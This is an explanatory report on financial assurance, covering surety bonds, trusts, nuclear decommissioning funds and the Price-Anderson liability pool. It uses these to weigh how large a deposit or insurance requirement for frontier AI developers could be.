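# The largest financial assurances ever posted, compared with the size of frontier AI developers

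## What is financial assurance, and why ask it of an AI developer?

Financial assurance is money, or a third party's guarantee, that secures a company's duty to pay for harm or clean-up. US regulators ask for it from operators of facilities and vessels such as landfills, hazardous-waste plants, ships carrying oil, offshore oil and gas installations, mines and nuclear power stations. They ask before anything goes wrong, because afterwards there may be no solvent company left to collect from.

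A company can lose no more than it owns. If its assets run out, limited liability stops creditors from claiming its shareholders' houses, savings or other businesses. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a shareholder, such as a parent company, liable, but victims cannot count on this. Losses beyond the company's assets therefore fall on the victims, or on the state if it steps in.

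Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies the term to any party that cannot pay in full the amount for which it is legally liable. Some writers reserve it for parties with no assets, but Shavell's wider definition is more useful here because it includes even a very rich company if the accident is large enough. Such a company has too little reason to take care, and too much reason to enter a dangerous business, because it does not pay for losses above its assets. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid for.

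Companies do leave such bills behind. Boyd's (2001) review of US practice, *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, describes firms that escaped environmental costs by going bankrupt, dissolving or abandoning their sites. Pollution often comes to light only after years or decades, which gives shareholders time to liquidate the company and take out its assets before anyone can sue. Boyd cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 40 medium-sized municipal waste firms, 37 of which had clean-up obligations larger than their net worth. He concludes that assurance rules significantly improve cost recovery and deterrence, though he criticises some programmes for requiring too little money or accepting weak instruments. The law article *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations*, by contrast, finds that many of the rules for energy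 sites are failing across the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with serious consequences for public funds.

The argument for requiring financial assurance from AI developers starts from the size of the harm that some experts fear. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He would also require them to insure against this liability, partly because they would otherwise be unable to pay the damages in full.

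By the following year he had come to think that this reason carried less weight. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether developers could survive a liability of about $20 billion, which he takes as the upper limit of what commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, which events have since overtaken, he thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay. For many of the start-ups he thought it entirely plausible, since most of what they owned was software, know-how and staff who were free to leave. He now ranks judgment-proofness below other distortions, such as the race for market share and the weak commercial return on research into rare disasters. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and states that it did not fund the article.)

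However, his $20 billion figure reflects how much insurers can bear, not how much an AI catastrophe would cost. A company that could absorb a $20 billion loss might still be judgment-proof against a loss of several hundred billion.

### The instruments

The US rules for hazardous-waste sites, made under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), provide a convenient list of financial assurance instruments. EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities* covers most of the instruments below and explains who pays under each if the operator fails.

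With a cash trust, the company gives money to a trustee, who holds it for one stated purpose, so the money is still there if the company fails. But a trust is rarely full on its first day. EPA's *RCRA Financial Assurance* explains that operators may fill it in instalments over a "pay-in period". If the company fails before the trust is full, the public pays the rest. The public also pays any shortfall if the trust's investments do badly or the work costs more than estimated.

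A surety bond is a guarantee by an insurer, the surety, to pay a set sum if the company fails in its duty. The company pays a premium and opens a standby trust, but nobody puts cash in the trust unless the company defaults, when the regulator tells the surety to fill it. Under a performance bond, the surety may do the work itself instead. EPA's *RCRA Subtitle C Financial Assurance Instrument Fact Sheet* (2015) notes that the surety may then pursue the company for what it has paid out, so the surety loses only what the company cannot repay. The public bears any loss above the bond's limit.

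The surety may itself go bankrupt, in which case the company has 60 days to find other cover. The surety may also try to cancel the bond, perhaps because it expects trouble. EPA's rules require the surety to give 120 days' notice and give the company 90 days to replace the bond. If the company cannot, the regulator can claim the money before the bond lapses.

A letter of credit is a bank's promise, made for a fee, to pay a named beneficiary on demand. The bank pays first and recovers what it can from the company, so the bank bears the credit risk. For a hazardous-waste site, the letter must be irrevocable and must match the current cost estimate. It can fall short if the bank becomes insolvent or the estimate is too low. It also uses up borrowing capacity, which a company already short of credit may not have.

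An insurer covers a loss up to the policy limit and ordinarily has no right to reclaim the money from the company. The insurer must hold enough capital to pay, and the policy must cover the event that occurs. Exclusions and limits can leave victims with much less than the headline sum. Insurance can also make the company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot cope with the most extreme AI risks and proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors put up money beforehand and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs.

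A retrospective premium is a payment that members of a pool owe only after one of them has an accident. US nuclear operators use this arrangement. Each member can spend its money on other things until an accident happens, and then the other members share the loss. The pool's ability to cover the loss therefore depends on its members' finances at that time. An accident that ruined the whole industry's business would weaken all the members' finances just as their payments fell due.

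A parent guarantee is a promise by another company, usually the owner, to pay if the operator does not. The guarantor puts up no money in advance, and the guarantee fails if the whole group does, so regulators test the guarantor's finances. One version of EPA's test requires an investment-grade bond rating and tangible net worth of more than $10 million and at least six times the estimated cost. Tangible net worth excludes software, brands and know-how, so an AI developer with a very high valuation could still fail this test.

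An operator can often use the same kind of test to vouch for itself, and US coal mining shows the danger. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) that regulators held about $10.2 billion in assurances for restoring mined land. Some of these were "self-bonds", backed only by the mine operator's own finances. Three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put outstanding self-bonds at $3.86 billion, of which companies then in bankruptcy owed $2.4 billion.

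Regulators told GAO that they struggled to replace a self-bond once an operator no longer qualified for one. Few sureties want to take on an operator in financial trouble. GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonding, and recorded that Congress had not done so as of February 2026. EPA advises regulators to obtain assurance while companies are still financially healthy. This advice also applies to the AI industry, which can raise capital easily today but may not be able to after a disaster.

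### Compensating victims, and giving the company something to lose

People ask for financial assurance to make sure victims are compensated, or to give the company something to lose if it breaks a commitment. The same sum can serve one purpose well and the other badly.

To be compensated, victims need to receive enough money, but it makes no difference to them whose money it is. Shavell points out that a government could protect victims without requiring anything of the company, by setting up a public fund or making potential victims buy their own insurance.

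A payout influences a company's conduct only if the money is the company's own or can be recovered from it. A surety bond meets this condition because the surety can recover what it pays from the company. A fully insured company loses nothing when an accident happens, so only the premium can give it a reason to take care. In Shavell's model, companies required to insure fully take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and price it, and no care if insurers cannot observe it. For AI, the premium's effect therefore depends on whether an insurer could tell a careful developer from a careless one before the premium was due.

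A requirement to hold assets avoids the insurer's problem, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it may shut out companies with few assets whose activity is worth having. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could pay for the risk they create. A large bond for AI developers would work the same way, favouring companies that are already rich.

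Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He says this is an appeal to intuition, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a deposit to produce caution. The challenge is weaker if a developer would instead forfeit money for missing a dated commitment that outsiders could check, such as a promised safety evaluation. Executives may think a major accident is remote, but they could miss a commitment like this in any year, so much smaller sums might matter.

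### Sorting the record sums

Large figures for assurance are easy to misread, so the following sections record whether the money in each case was posted, promised or paid, whether it came from one company or many, and whether it covered a known cost or an uncertain harm.

Posted money is already set aside or guaranteed by a third party, and includes cash in a trust, surety bonds, letters of credit, and insurance up to its limit. Promised money is owed only if called, and includes retrospective premiums, self-bonds and parent guarantees. A parent is legally a separate company, but its fortunes are too closely tied to the operator's to count its guarantee as outside security. Paid money is what a company handed over after the harm, as BP did with its Deepwater Horizon trust. A paid sum can show how much a company was able to raise under pressure, but it isn't evidence that any government ever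 obtained as much in advance.

The number of contributors matters because a pool can be large even when each member has committed rather little. Comparing a whole industry's total with the valuation of a single AI developer would overstate how much each company in the older industry had committed, so the fair comparison is with one member's share.

The method for setting the amount depends on whether it covers a known cost or an uncertain harm. The operator of a waste site estimates what a third party would charge to close it, adjusts the estimate every year for inflation, and secures that amount. There is no such estimate for the harm an accident could do to outsiders, so EPA's rules set flat minimums: $1 million per sudden accident, with a yearly total of $2 million, and $3 million per slow leak from sites such as landfills, with a yearly total of $6 million. An AI catastrophe is closer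 to an accident, because no contractor can quote a price for it. Precedents from decommissioning therefore give little guidance on how large the sum for AI should be, though they do show that companies can secure large sums over time.

### The bonding gap

The bonding gap is the amount by which the sum posted falls short of a stated yardstick, which may be the company's valuation, its cash, its spending or the possible harm. The yardstick must be stated because the choice can greatly change the gap. Suppose a hypothetical developer valued at $500 billion, with $40 billion in cash and capital spending of $50 billion a year, posts $10 billion. The gap is $490 billion against its valuation, $30 billion against its cash, $40 billion against a year's capital spending and $990 billion against a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage.

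A developer's cash and spending help show what it could afford to post now, and the possible harm helps show whether victims would be fully compensated. Valuation indicates how much shareholders have at stake, but it is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it is a price for the company's shares, not money the company holds. To raise money, the company would have to sell new shares or borrow just after the disaster. In Trout's discussion of this case for OpenAI, investors might put in more money to keep the company alive or rush to sell, and the company could be in bankruptcy before victims had received much.

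## How much is set aside to dismantle nuclear plants?

When a nuclear power station closes, its owner has to take the reactor apart, dispose of the radioactive pieces and clean up the site. This work, called decommissioning, costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor, and the owner has to pay for it after the plant has stopped earning money. Governments therefore make owners save for it while the plant is running.

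The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adds up these savings every two years. NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) gives about $84 billion for 94 operating reactors and about $11.5 billion for 23 reactors in decommissioning, for a total of about $95.5 billion at 31 December 2024. Nearly all of it is money held in trusts, although the balances for the closed reactors may include some parent guarantees, which are promises to pay. The total belongs to dozens of private and public utilities.

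### How the NRC sets the minimum

The minimum comes from a formula in NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*. It depends on the type of reactor and on its thermal power *P*, meaning the heat it produces, in megawatts. In January 1986 dollars, the amounts are:

- for a pressurised-water reactor, $(75 + 0.0088*P*) million, or a flat $105 million from 3,400 megawatts upwards;
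- for a boiling-water reactor, $(104 + 0.009*P*) million, or a flat $135 million from 3,400 megawatts upwards.

Reactors below 1,200 megawatts count as if they produced 1,200. Every year the owner must multiply the 1986 amount by a factor of at least

0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*

where *L*, *E* and *B* show how far the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen. Labour and energy costs come from regional government statistics, and burial costs from a separate NRC report.

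Suppose, as a made-up example, that labour now costs four times as much as in 1986, energy three times and burial ten times. The factor is 2.60 + 0.39 + 2.20 = 5.19. The 1986 amount for a 3,000-megawatt pressurised-water reactor is $101.4 million, so its owner would need about $526 million today.

The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report* lists minimum decommissioning funding of $416 million for each of four reactors in Texas, $570 million for each of the three at Palo Verde in Arizona, and $817 million for Hope Creek in New Jersey.

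NRC staff acknowledge that the formula does not give the actual cost of decommissioning a plant, but say it ensures that owners have "the bulk of the funds". An owner may instead use its own estimate for the site if it is at least the formula amount. The estimate for Diablo Canyon 2 in California is $1.29 billion, more than twice the minimum for a Palo Verde reactor. The formula covers only radiological work, not storing spent fuel or removing uncontaminated buildings.

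### Who holds the money

An owner can pay the whole sum before the plant starts up, which the NRC calls prepayment, or pay into an "external sinking fund" at intervals over the plant's life. In both cases, it must keep the money separate from its own assets and outside its administrative control. The trustee holding the money must be a government agency or an institution whose trust business a state or federal agency supervises.

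When a plant's owner is not a rate-regulated utility, the fund's trustee also may not buy securities issued by the owner or any other nuclear operator. Without this rule, an accident that crashed the industry's share prices could empty the funds. A trust for AI developers would need a similar rule, because a portfolio full of AI shares could collapse just when the money was needed.

A sinking fund is only partly full for most of its life, so the NRC looks at who will supply the rest. An owner may rely on the fund alone if it can recover the full cost from its customers, through either regulated electricity prices or a charge that customers cannot avoid by changing supplier. Other owners must cover the shortfall with a guarantee such as a surety bond, letter of credit, insurance or parent guarantee. They may also rely on contracts that require electricity buyers to pay for decommissioning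 whether or not the plant runs. Federal bodies that own reactors need only state that they will obtain the money when necessary.

The NRC requires surety bonds and letters of credit to renew automatically unless the issuer gives at least 90 days' notice. If the owner does not find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of receiving that notice, the issuer must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond or letter of credit expires. The NRC does not have to prove that the owner has defaulted.

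Owners sometimes replace one form of financial assurance with another when a licence changes hands. In March 2025, GE Hitachi transferred two small closed reactors at Vallecitos to NorthStar, a decommissioning company. According to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2*, GE got its surety bonds back, and cash in a trust at BNY Mellon replaced them.

### Growth over decades

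Investment returns supply much of the money. The NRC generally lets owners assume that a fund will earn up to 2% a year above inflation, which would double its purchasing power in about 35 years. Owners usually hope for more. Constellation Energy, a large US power company, aims for 6.2% to 7.1% a year before tax and inflation.

Decommissioning funds build up slowly at first. At the end of 2024, the two newest reactors on the NRC's list, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had $39 million and $24 million, against a minimum of $549 million each. The NRC lists a projected balance of $996 million for Vogtle 3 before it closes in 2062. At 2% real growth, the money already in the fund would provide about $81 million of that. The rest has to come from later contributions and what they earn, or from another form of assurance.

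If Vogtle 3 had closed permanently at the end of 2024, its trust would have held about 7% of the minimum. When a reactor shuts early, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner may take to make up the shortfall. In the meantime, the public relies on the owner's finances and its power to charge customers.

Older plants have much more set aside. The average operating reactor has a fund of nearly $900 million. Diablo Canyon 2 has the largest fund for a single reactor, at $2.52 billion, and the three reactors at Palo Verde have $4.67 billion in total, the most of any station.

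Balances have also risen quickly. According to the NRC, operating reactors had about $67 billion set aside in December 2022, and reactors in decommissioning had $11.7 billion. The funds of operating reactors grew by about a quarter over the next two years. Callan (2025), an investment consultancy, surveyed a slightly different group of reactors and put the 2024 total at $100 billion. It attributes most of the growth to the stock market, since the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 58% over the same two years.

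Callan also found that the funds covered almost 100% of estimated decommissioning costs in 2024, up from 82.5% in 2022 and the highest level since its study began in 2007. A long fall in share prices could cause a shortfall again, even if every owner kept up its payments.

### What the 2025 review found

Owners of operating reactors must report to the NRC on their dismantling funds by 31 March every two years. Owners report annually if their plant has closed, is within five years of closing, or is part of a merger or acquisition. Each report on an operating reactor gives the amount required, the amount saved, a schedule for collecting the rest, and the assumptions about costs and returns. According to Radwaste Solutions, a trade magazine, the NRC updated its guidance in February 2025 on estimating dismantling costs, shortly before the latest reports were due.

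If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the time the next report is due. It can add money to the fund, obtain a guarantee from its parent company or wait for the fund to grow. The NRC may also change the payment schedule.

In the 2025 reports, NRC staff found no shortfall at any of the 94 operating reactors, even though the projected balances of two reactors are lower than the listed cost. Perry in Ohio should have $652 million when it closes, less than the minimum of $697 million. Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania should have $415 million, less than the site estimate of $921 million.

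The staff do not automatically treat such a gap as a shortfall, because a fund keeps earning returns during the work. Owners have up to 60 years to finish decommissioning and can leave a reactor standing for much of that time. But the Beaver Valley fund would take about 40 years to reach the estimated cost, assuming 2% real growth and no withdrawals. The plant's assurance appears to depend heavily on investment returns after it closes.

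The staff also accepted the funding of all 23 reactors in decommissioning, two of which needed extra support. Fermi 1 in Michigan was $24.4 million short, and its owner, DTE Energy, covered the gap with a $35 million guarantee. Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania had $179 million for $259 million of remaining work. Its owner, Constellation, can raise a charge on electricity customers to make up the difference.

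These reviews test whether the money will be enough, but supervision of how owners spend it has been weaker. The consultancy Crowe examined that supervision for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* and recommended closer monitoring of withdrawals, written procedures and a master list of sites with special licence conditions.

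### The largest US owner

Constellation Energy has the largest decommissioning funds of any US nuclear plant owner. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to the US securities regulator, lists $17.3 billion at the end of 2024, about 18% of the national total, and $19.4 billion at the end of 2025. The company reported $20.5 billion in its accounts for the second quarter of 2026.

Constellation's market value at the end of 2025 was roughly $111 billion, and the trust funds equalled about 17% or 18% of that. The market value estimate multiplies the 312 million shares Constellation had at the year end by about $355, the value it put on each share one week later when it issued 49.4 million shares to buy Calpine, another power company.

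That percentage changes with the share price. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation bought back 7.1 million shares for about $276 each. At that price, the company's 355 million shares after the Calpine deal were worth about $98 billion at the end of June. The funds then equaled about 21% of the company's value, mainly because the share price had fallen.

Constellation says the money in these funds came from the plants' previous owners and their customers, so its shareholders gave up far less than a fifth of their company to build them. It still collects about $4 million a year from customers of PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, and about $1 million a year from customers in Texas. The funds grew by almost $2.1 billion in 2025, so investment returns must account for nearly all of the increase.

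Constellation's shareholders carry some of the risk. The company must generally make up any shortfall itself, but it can collect more from customers for the South Texas plant and for the plants that PECO used to own. For the former PECO plants, it bears the first $50 million of any shortfall and 5% of the rest. At many of its plants, it must also return any surplus to customers. At the end of 2025, it recorded $5.3 billion owed to utilities under these arrangements, more than a quarter of the value of the funds.

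Constellation also cannot use the $19.4 billion as a single pool, because each reactor has its own fund, which generally may not pay for work at another reactor. At the closed Zion station in Illinois, Constellation expects to owe $170 million for the spent-fuel store but has only $67 million set aside. It must cover any shortfall itself, even though the funds for other reactors hold more than they need.

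### Funds in the UK, France and Germany

The UK's Nuclear Liabilities Fund pays for decommissioning and managing spent fuel at the nuclear stations that EDF Energy, the British arm of the French state-owned company EDF, took over. The fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) gives total assets of about £20.7 billion in March 2025. It had paid out £2.4 billion by then, £0.6 billion of it in the latest year, according to the chair's statement.

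About £16 billion of the total is in the National Loans Fund, the British government's account for borrowing and lending. EDF Energy's creditors cannot touch that money, but the government will have to find the cash when the bills are due. Only a little over £4 billion is in other investments, which have grown by 6.9% a year over ten years.

The British state is also taking over much of the decommissioning work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Closing the circle* reports that in 2021 the government exercised an option to transfer EDF Energy's advanced gas-cooled reactors to the public Nuclear Decommissioning Authority once the company has removed their fuel.

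In France, EDF must hold "dedicated assets" for the long-term costs of dismantling its reactors and managing their waste. EDF's *2026 half-year results* (2026) reports that these assets returned 5.9% in the first half of 2026, up from 1.9% a year earlier, and estimates that the improvement was worth €1.7 billion. If four percentage points of return are worth that much, the portfolio is about €40 billion, or about twice the size of Constellation's funds, but this is only a rough inference. EDF has no stock-market value to compare with the portfolio, because the French state owns the whole company.

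In 2017, Germany's nuclear utilities transferred about €24 billion to KENFO, a public fund that pays for storing their radioactive waste. In exchange, the state took over the duty to pay for storage and the risk that it would cost more than expected. The utilities remained responsible for dismantling the plants, so KENFO covers different costs from the American trusts.

The German transfer shows that a government can quickly collect a very large sum from a few companies. But the utilities had known about this cost for decades and had already recorded it in their accounts, whereas a deposit against a possible AI disaster would be a new demand.

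### Why these funds could grow so large

Every reactor eventually closes and has to be dismantled, and engineers can estimate the cost. Because owners can dispute only the amount, a regulator can more easily demand the full sum, and an accountant can more easily treat it as an ordinary cost of producing electricity.

In many cases customers paid that cost through a small charge that regulated utilities could add to electricity bills, so the utilities' shareholders had less reason to resist. AI developers have no regulator that sets their prices and lets them recover the cost this way, and their customers can often switch to a competitor if prices rise.

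The owners also had plenty of time to save. The US rules date from 1988, and a reactor may run for 40 years or more, long enough for its fund to survive several bad years in the stock market. An AI developer would have to post money much faster if the danger were only a few years away. Its fund would then look more like Vogtle 3's than Palo Verde's, unless the developer paid the whole sum at the start.

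These funds were possible because nuclear plants are certain to need dismantling, but that purpose also limits what the money can pay for. The NRC defines decommissioning as taking a plant safely out of service and reducing its radioactivity until the licence can end. Trustees may not use the money to compensate people injured or forced from their homes by an accident. Those claims fall under a separate US law, the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability to $16.3 billion per accident at the end of 2025, according to Constellation's note on *Commitments and Contingencies*.

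## How much can pooled liability funds pay after an accident?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who pays when an accident at a US nuclear plant harms people or property outside it. Owners of large reactors pool their liability and could owe $16.3 billion for one accident. They carry $500 million of insurance for each site and have promised to pay the rest if an accident happens, but they have not set aside most of the total.

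Victims depend on this pool because, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, all other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A family whose house was contaminated could not claim on its home insurance. The pool covers injury, illness, death, property damage and evacuees' living costs. It does not cover damage to the plant itself, for which owners must buy at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance.

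### The layers

The first layer is ordinary liability insurance. Each site must carry as much as insurers will sell, which has been $500 million since January 2024. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that pool the risk, writes all the policies. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, or roughly 0.2% of the sum insured, and about $1.5 million across all sites.

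*SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021), a draft of the NRC's report to Congress with the chairman's edits, lists 23 insurers in the group in 2019, each liable only for its own share of a loss. They passed 27.1% of the risk to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear industry's own mutual insurer, so the industry partly insures itself even in this layer.

If damages exceed $500 million, the second layer begins. The owner of every reactor in the pool must pay an equal share of the excess, called the retrospective premium, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool has 95 reactors, including 94 in operation and San Onofre 1 in California, which has closed but still takes part.

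If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners can also owe a surcharge of up to 5% of the retrospective premium, or $7.9 million per reactor. Congress decides whether to provide anything beyond that. In 1988 it set a goal of "full and prompt compensation" for all claims. The president must send Congress an estimate of the damage and proposals for paying, but the law does not specify where the money would come from.

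The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, works out the total as follows:

- 95 × $158.0 million = $15.0 billion in retrospective premiums;
- $15.0 billion + $500 million of insurance = $15.5 billion;
- with the surcharge, 95 × $165.9 million + $500 million = about $16.3 billion.

Other official and industry documents give different totals, mostly because they count a different number of reactors or predate the latest inflation adjustment. The NRC raises the retrospective premium for inflation at least every five years, most recently in 2023. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing counted 94 reactors, which explains the $16.1 billion total in the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024).

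| Source | Total | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, without surcharge | $15.5 billion | 95 × $158.0 million + $500 million |
| Congressional Research Service, with surcharge | $16.3 billion | 95 × $165.9 million + $500 million |
| American Nuclear Society | $16.1 billion | 94 × $165.9 million + $500 million |
| Hanson | $13.4 billion | 94 × $137.6 million + $450 million |
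| American Nuclear Insurers | $13.1 billion | 95 × $137.6 million, second layer only |

The total also falls by up to $165.9 million each time a reactor leaves the pool. The US had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and the NRC has let owners of closed plants withdraw from the second layer as they dismantle the plants.

### How the promised money would arrive

Owners can be made to pay at most $24.7 million of the $158 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion for all 95 reactors, so the second layer would take more than six years to collect. In the first year, victims could draw on about $2.8 billion, including the insurance, unless somebody lent money against the later instalments.

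The delay also makes the promised money worth less than its face value. At an interest rate of 5%, the $15.0 billion would be worth about $13.2 billion on the day of the accident if owners paid it in yearly instalments starting immediately.

Congress limited the instalments to protect the owners' finances. For its report to Congress, the NRC updated finance professor Ronald Melicher's 1976 method for testing what owners could afford. The draft that Hanson edited concludes that the owners it examined could pay $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. Above $50 million, small owners and owners of several reactors might start to have trouble. The present limit is near the bottom of that range, so the industry could probably pay faster than the law requires.

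Every year owners must show the NRC that they could pay. Under NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, they may do this with a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities in escrow or a certified financial statement. The statement must show enough cash, or enough cash flow within three months, to pay the premium (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Filing a statement shows only that the owner was solvent that year, and does not post the owner's share as a letter of credit does.

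If an owner defaults on its premium, the insurers or the NRC pay first and then try to recover the money. The standard policy for the second layer, in eCFR's *Appendix I*, limits cover to the premiums the insurers receive plus their own contingent liability. American Nuclear Insurers says it would advance unpaid premiums under this arrangement and collect them later with interest. Each owner also signs an agreement with the NRC, reproduced in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements* (2025), under which the NRC pays any retrospective premium the owner does not and the owner must reimburse it.

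This makes the promise more reliable for victims, but taxpayers would bear the loss if a bankrupt owner could not reimburse the NRC. The government charges no one in advance for taking on this risk, whereas a bank would charge a fee for a letter of credit.

The owner of the damaged plant pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner. It would also lose its plant and perhaps its business, but the pool does little to make careless owners pay more than careful ones. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant, at up to $494 million a year, so large owners have a reason to watch how their competitors run their reactors.

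The second layer reaches $15 billion because it has 95 contributions. If six AI companies had to promise the same total, as they might under proposals to copy the scheme, each would owe $2.5 billion.

### The bargain of 1957 and its later versions

In the mid-1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but insurers could offer only $60 million of cover. Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry if one accident could bankrupt them.

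Congress limited total liability for a reactor accident to $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 prices. The reactor's owner had to buy the $60 million of insurance then available, and the government would pay the next $500 million. In return for the limit, victims had a source of money that did not depend on the owner's solvency. Since a 1966 amendment, victims of a severe release of radiation have had to prove their loss and its cause, but not that anyone was at fault.

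In 1975 Congress began shifting the government's share to the industry by adding retrospective premiums of $5 million per reactor, so the government's obligation shrank as more reactors opened. When the 80th reactor received its licence in November 1982, the premiums came to $400 million and the insurance to $160 million, which together equalled the old limit of $560 million. After that, the federal government did not have to cover large reactors, apart from its guarantee against defaults.

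The limit rose steeply in 1988, to more than $7 billion, when Congress raised the premium to $63 million per reactor. Congress raised the premium again in 2005, to $95.8 million, and the other increases have come from inflation adjustments.

Nearly all the growth has been in the promised layer. The $60 million of insurance available in 1957 was worth $546 million in 2019 prices, more than the $450 million that insurers offered from 2017. So private insurers were risking less on a single site in real terms, even after sixty years in which no accident exceeded the first layer. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that insurers will cover much larger AI risks once they know the industry better, though nuclear insurers have had very few claims to learn from.

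Small reactors still have something like the 1957 arrangement. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts electric buy at most $74 million of insurance and owe no retrospective premiums. The government covers damage above their insurance, up to a total of $560 million. A new type of plant can therefore receive public cover that the established industry no longer gets.

The Act's power to cover new reactors was due to expire at the end of 2025. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a law firm's note, reports that the NRC recommended an extension of only 10 years, instead of the usual 20, because new reactor designs were on the way. Congress instead extended it by 40 years, to 31 December 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). Congress can still amend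 the law before then, but it no longer has an earlier expiry date forcing it to review the scheme.

### What Three Mile Island cost

The scheme's largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of cover for the site. According to the American Nuclear Society, the insurers' staff arrived the day after the accident and had advanced money to 2,400 people by 2 April.

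Most of the early payments were small. The insurers paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 claimants for evacuation costs and over $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages. In 1981 they agreed to pay $20 million to businesses and residents within 25 miles for economic losses and $5 million for a public health fund. Litigation continued until 2003.

The insurers paid about $71 million in total, $42 million in compensation and $29 million to handle and contest claims. The first layer covered all of it. Cleaning up the plant cost far more, about $973 million over 12 years, but that was the owner's responsibility and Price-Anderson did not cover it.

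The accident shows that the insurers could pay evacuees within days, much sooner than a trial would allow. It is weak evidence of how they would handle a disaster, because the reactor released little radiation and the NRC found no detectable health effects. No accident has required the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how reliably the 95 payments would arrive during a crisis.

### Is the limit a subsidy?

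Critics say the limit is an unjustified subsidy because it saves owners from paying the full cost of the worst accidents. They argue that this makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is and gives owners less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than their share of the pool.

*The Price-Anderson Act*, which Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) prepared for the NRC as its report to Congress, sets out the defence of the scheme. The draft edited by Hanson argues that the scheme has brought private companies into the industry and secured a large sum for victims at "a negligible cost to the public". The American Nuclear Society, which represents people who work in the field, adds that claimants can go to one federal court instead of suing a long list of suppliers.

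Taxpayers have so far paid a negligible amount. Insurers paid about $522 million in nuclear liability claims between 1957 and 2018, without drawing on the retrospective premiums. But a guarantee or a limit can be valuable even if nobody has used it yet. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs outsiders $100 billion. The $83.7 billion above the liability limit then amounts to an expected loss of $837,000 a year, not far below the $1.1 million that the owner of a single reactor pays for insurance. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is only $83,700. The size of the subsidy therefore depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

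Defenders of the liability limit note that companies have repeatedly told Congress they would refuse to build reactors without it. If that is true, the limit must be worth a good deal to the companies, which also supports the critics' case.

However, abolishing the limit would not produce $83.7 billion for victims. Most owners could not pay that much, which would make them judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. The limit deprives victims only of what they could have collected from the owner's remaining assets. That might be very little for a company that owned one damaged reactor. It could be much more for Constellation, whose shares were worth about $98 billion in mid-2026, if a court let victims collect from more than the subsidiary that held the plant. The limit thus gives the most protection to the richest owners, who could also most easily post more money.

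### Fukushima

The draft report to Congress estimates that a severe American accident might cost people outside the plant between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion. The range is based on the worst accident modelled in each of a set of studies that owners submitted when renewing their licences. The pool would cover the lowest estimate in full and about 29% of the highest.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 was worse. After an earthquake and tsunami, three reactors released radiation and the authorities evacuated the surrounding area. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public had exceeded $90 billion. Hanson's draft and the American Nuclear Society put total damages at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars. The pool's $16.3 billion is about 18% of the smaller figure and 8% of the larger.

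The Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident involving three reactors would have a higher limit of $47.8 billion because owners would owe a retrospective premium for each damaged reactor. This is still only about half of $90 billion, and owners would owe almost $500 million for every reactor in the pool. If the annual limits also tripled, to about $74 million per reactor, they would exceed the $50 million at which the NRC's study expected some owners to struggle.

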